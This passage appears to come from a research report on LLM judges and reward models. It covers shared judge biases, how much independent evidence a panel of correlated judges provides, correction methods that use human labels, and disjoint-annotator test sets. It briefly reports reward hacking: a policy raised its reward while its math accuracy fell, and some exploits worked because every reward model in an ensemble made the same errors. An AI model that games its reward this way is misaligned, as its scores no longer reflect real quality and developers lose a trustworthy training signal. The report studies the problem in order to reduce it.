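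Projection requires the developer to name the feature first. Representation anchoring, which keeps a reward model close to its base model during training, avoids this requirement but recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost between sources. Developers can also intervene earlier, in the judge that supplies the labels. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) describes internal directions that switch off a judge's position and length biases, and warns that someone could use the same directions to strengthen those biases.

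### Why a panel of judges can share one quirk

Adding more judges also dilutes each judge's quirks, but averaging their scores doesn't remove a taste they share. Suppose three LLM judges add 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to an answer's score for every 100 words, an average of 0.6. In the first section's pair, A is better by 1.0 and B is 200 words longer. B's extra length adds 1.2 to its average score, so the pool still favors B, the worse answer.

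The effect of such overlap has a standard formula. If the errors of K judges correlate at ρ on average, the judges provide as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many judges a developer adds, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine LLMs from seven model families was worth. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On preference pairs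 from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent ones.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 92% accurate on average on RewardBench pairs. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

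Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark, because accurate judges all appear wrong wherever the reference label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 5% of pairs, their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.40. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they used ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

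Mixing strong and weak judges added more independent information than mixing judges from different companies. The leading models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67.3% to 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. But on RewardBench, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok achieved without the small models.

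These correlations measure all shared errors, and shared quirks are only one cause. They still make agreement between judges a less reliable check for quirks. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about disagreement, which reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors they all share.

Combining several reward models has the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models are harder for a policy to exploit than a single one, especially if their base models were pretrained separately. Some exploits still worked because all the models in a group made similar errors. Models trained on the same labels can all learn the same quirk. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluators eventually earned rising rewards while its accuracy on math problems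 fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Mixing sources with opposite preferences can lead reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. Reward models trained on pairs with conflicting preferences tended to do this in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

A developer may do better to choose one judge with acceptable tastes. Hou and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor guide to that choice, because two equally accurate judges can have different quirks. *JudgeProfile* (2026) adds that even a judge that correctly identifies every attribute of an answer needs someone to specify which attributes matter most.

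### Combining people and judges

Human labels can correct a quirk that LLM judges share, but adding a few to a large pool has little effect. Suppose people choose A on 65% of a certain kind of pair and the judge chooses it on 45%. With 1,000 human labels and 60,000 from the judge, 45.3% of the combined labels favor A. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that simple mixing may even reinforce the judge's bias.

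It helps more to have the judge label the same pairs as the people. If it chooses A on 45% of those 1,000 pairs and on 46% of the other 60,000, the corrected estimate is 65 + (46 − 45) = 66%. The judge's quirk cancels because it affects both of the judge's figures equally. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write the general form of this correction as

loss = loss on human labels + λ × (judge's loss on new pairs − judge's loss on the pairs people labeled),

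where λ sets how much the judge's labels count. The term in parentheses is zero on average if both sets of pairs come from the same distribution, so it adds information without adding bias.

Using human labels to correct a judge's bias adds noise. Unless the judge's errors are of a very special kind, part of that noise shrinks only as people label more pairs, no matter how many the judge labels. To reduce the noise, *ABC-Align* leaves some of the judge's bias uncorrected when the judge seems close to the people. Frankel and colleagues report that this works better than earlier corrections when human labels are scarce. Any such correction moves the reward model toward the preferences of the people who supplied the trusted labels, including any quirks they share.

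Developers can also divide the labeling between an LLM and people. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an LLM label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They kept the LLM's label where the reward model strongly agreed with it, reversed it where the reward model strongly disagreed, and sent the pairs in between to people. After several rounds, the labels matched human preferences about as well as a fully human-labeled dataset, with 6 to 7% of the human work.

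This routing is good at finding an LLM's erratic mistakes but could miss its consistent biases. A reward model that has learned the LLM's bias toward longer answers will strongly agree whenever the LLM picks a much longer one, so the routing doesn't send those pairs to people. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the pairs with strong agreement, but that sample contains less than 0.1% of the data. A random sample of a few hundred pairs, labeled by both people and the LLM, would be a better safeguard.

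Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model how the judge's preferences deviate from people's and select pairs that help separate that deviation from human preferences. They tested the method with 17 judges on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Reward models trained on a few human labels alone predicted held-out votes with 56.8% accuracy. Adding judge labels on random pairs raised this to 58.2%, and selecting the pairs added only 0.05 points more. Nearly all of the accuracy gain therefore came from having the judge's labels and a model of its bias, although selection did bring the resulting policy closer to a reference based on human labels.

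### What a disjoint-annotator test set would require

A benchmark score can't show whether a remedy has removed an annotator's quirk if the benchmark's labels contain the same quirk. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 for a related reason, since LLMs helped decide some of its correct answers. A disjoint-annotator test is a better check because its labels come from people or judges who contributed nothing to training.

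Such a test set needs a code for each annotator, so that developers can keep all of one person's labels on the same side of the split. A random code is enough, without names or demographic details. The held-out prompts must also be absent from training. Ideally, annotators from the training pool and new ones would label the same held-out pairs, so that a difference in accuracy couldn't come from differences in the text. The dataset should keep every individual label, because merging them loses the record of who disagreed.

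Testing a reward model on new annotators also requires many of them. InstructGPT's reward model was about 3 points less accurate on new labelers, and a test would need roughly 1,900 independent labels from each group to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Labels from one person aren't independent, so the formula for correlated judges applies here too. If each person supplied 100 labels and the reward model's errors on them correlated at just 0.02, 1,900 labels would provide only as much information as about 640 independent ones.

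Among public datasets, Community Alignment comes closest to supporting a test on individual annotators whose labels weren't used in training. Verhoeven and colleagues have trained reward models on labels from different subsets of its 3,603 annotators, and holding out a tenth of the annotators would leave about 23,000 comparisons for testing. PRISM also links choices to participants, but they started their own conversations, so holding out annotators also changes the prompts. MultiPref suits a comparison between label sources, because crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 labeled the same pairs. UltraFeedback's ratings all come from GPT-4, so testing on a different annotator would require new labels. HelpSteer3-Preference excludes the judgments that agreed least, which removes part of what the test should measure.

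Developers can also use annotator codes to train reward models that take the annotator's identity into account, but this has added little accuracy within a single pool of annotators.

Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited their raters separately from whoever labeled Skywork's data, so their study already serves as a small disjoint-annotator test. Each rater could judge at most three pairs per feature, so no single person's taste could dominate the result. But with only 100 edited pairs per feature, the test can detect only large differences. It covers length, structure, jargon and sycophancy, but not vagueness, because the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves.
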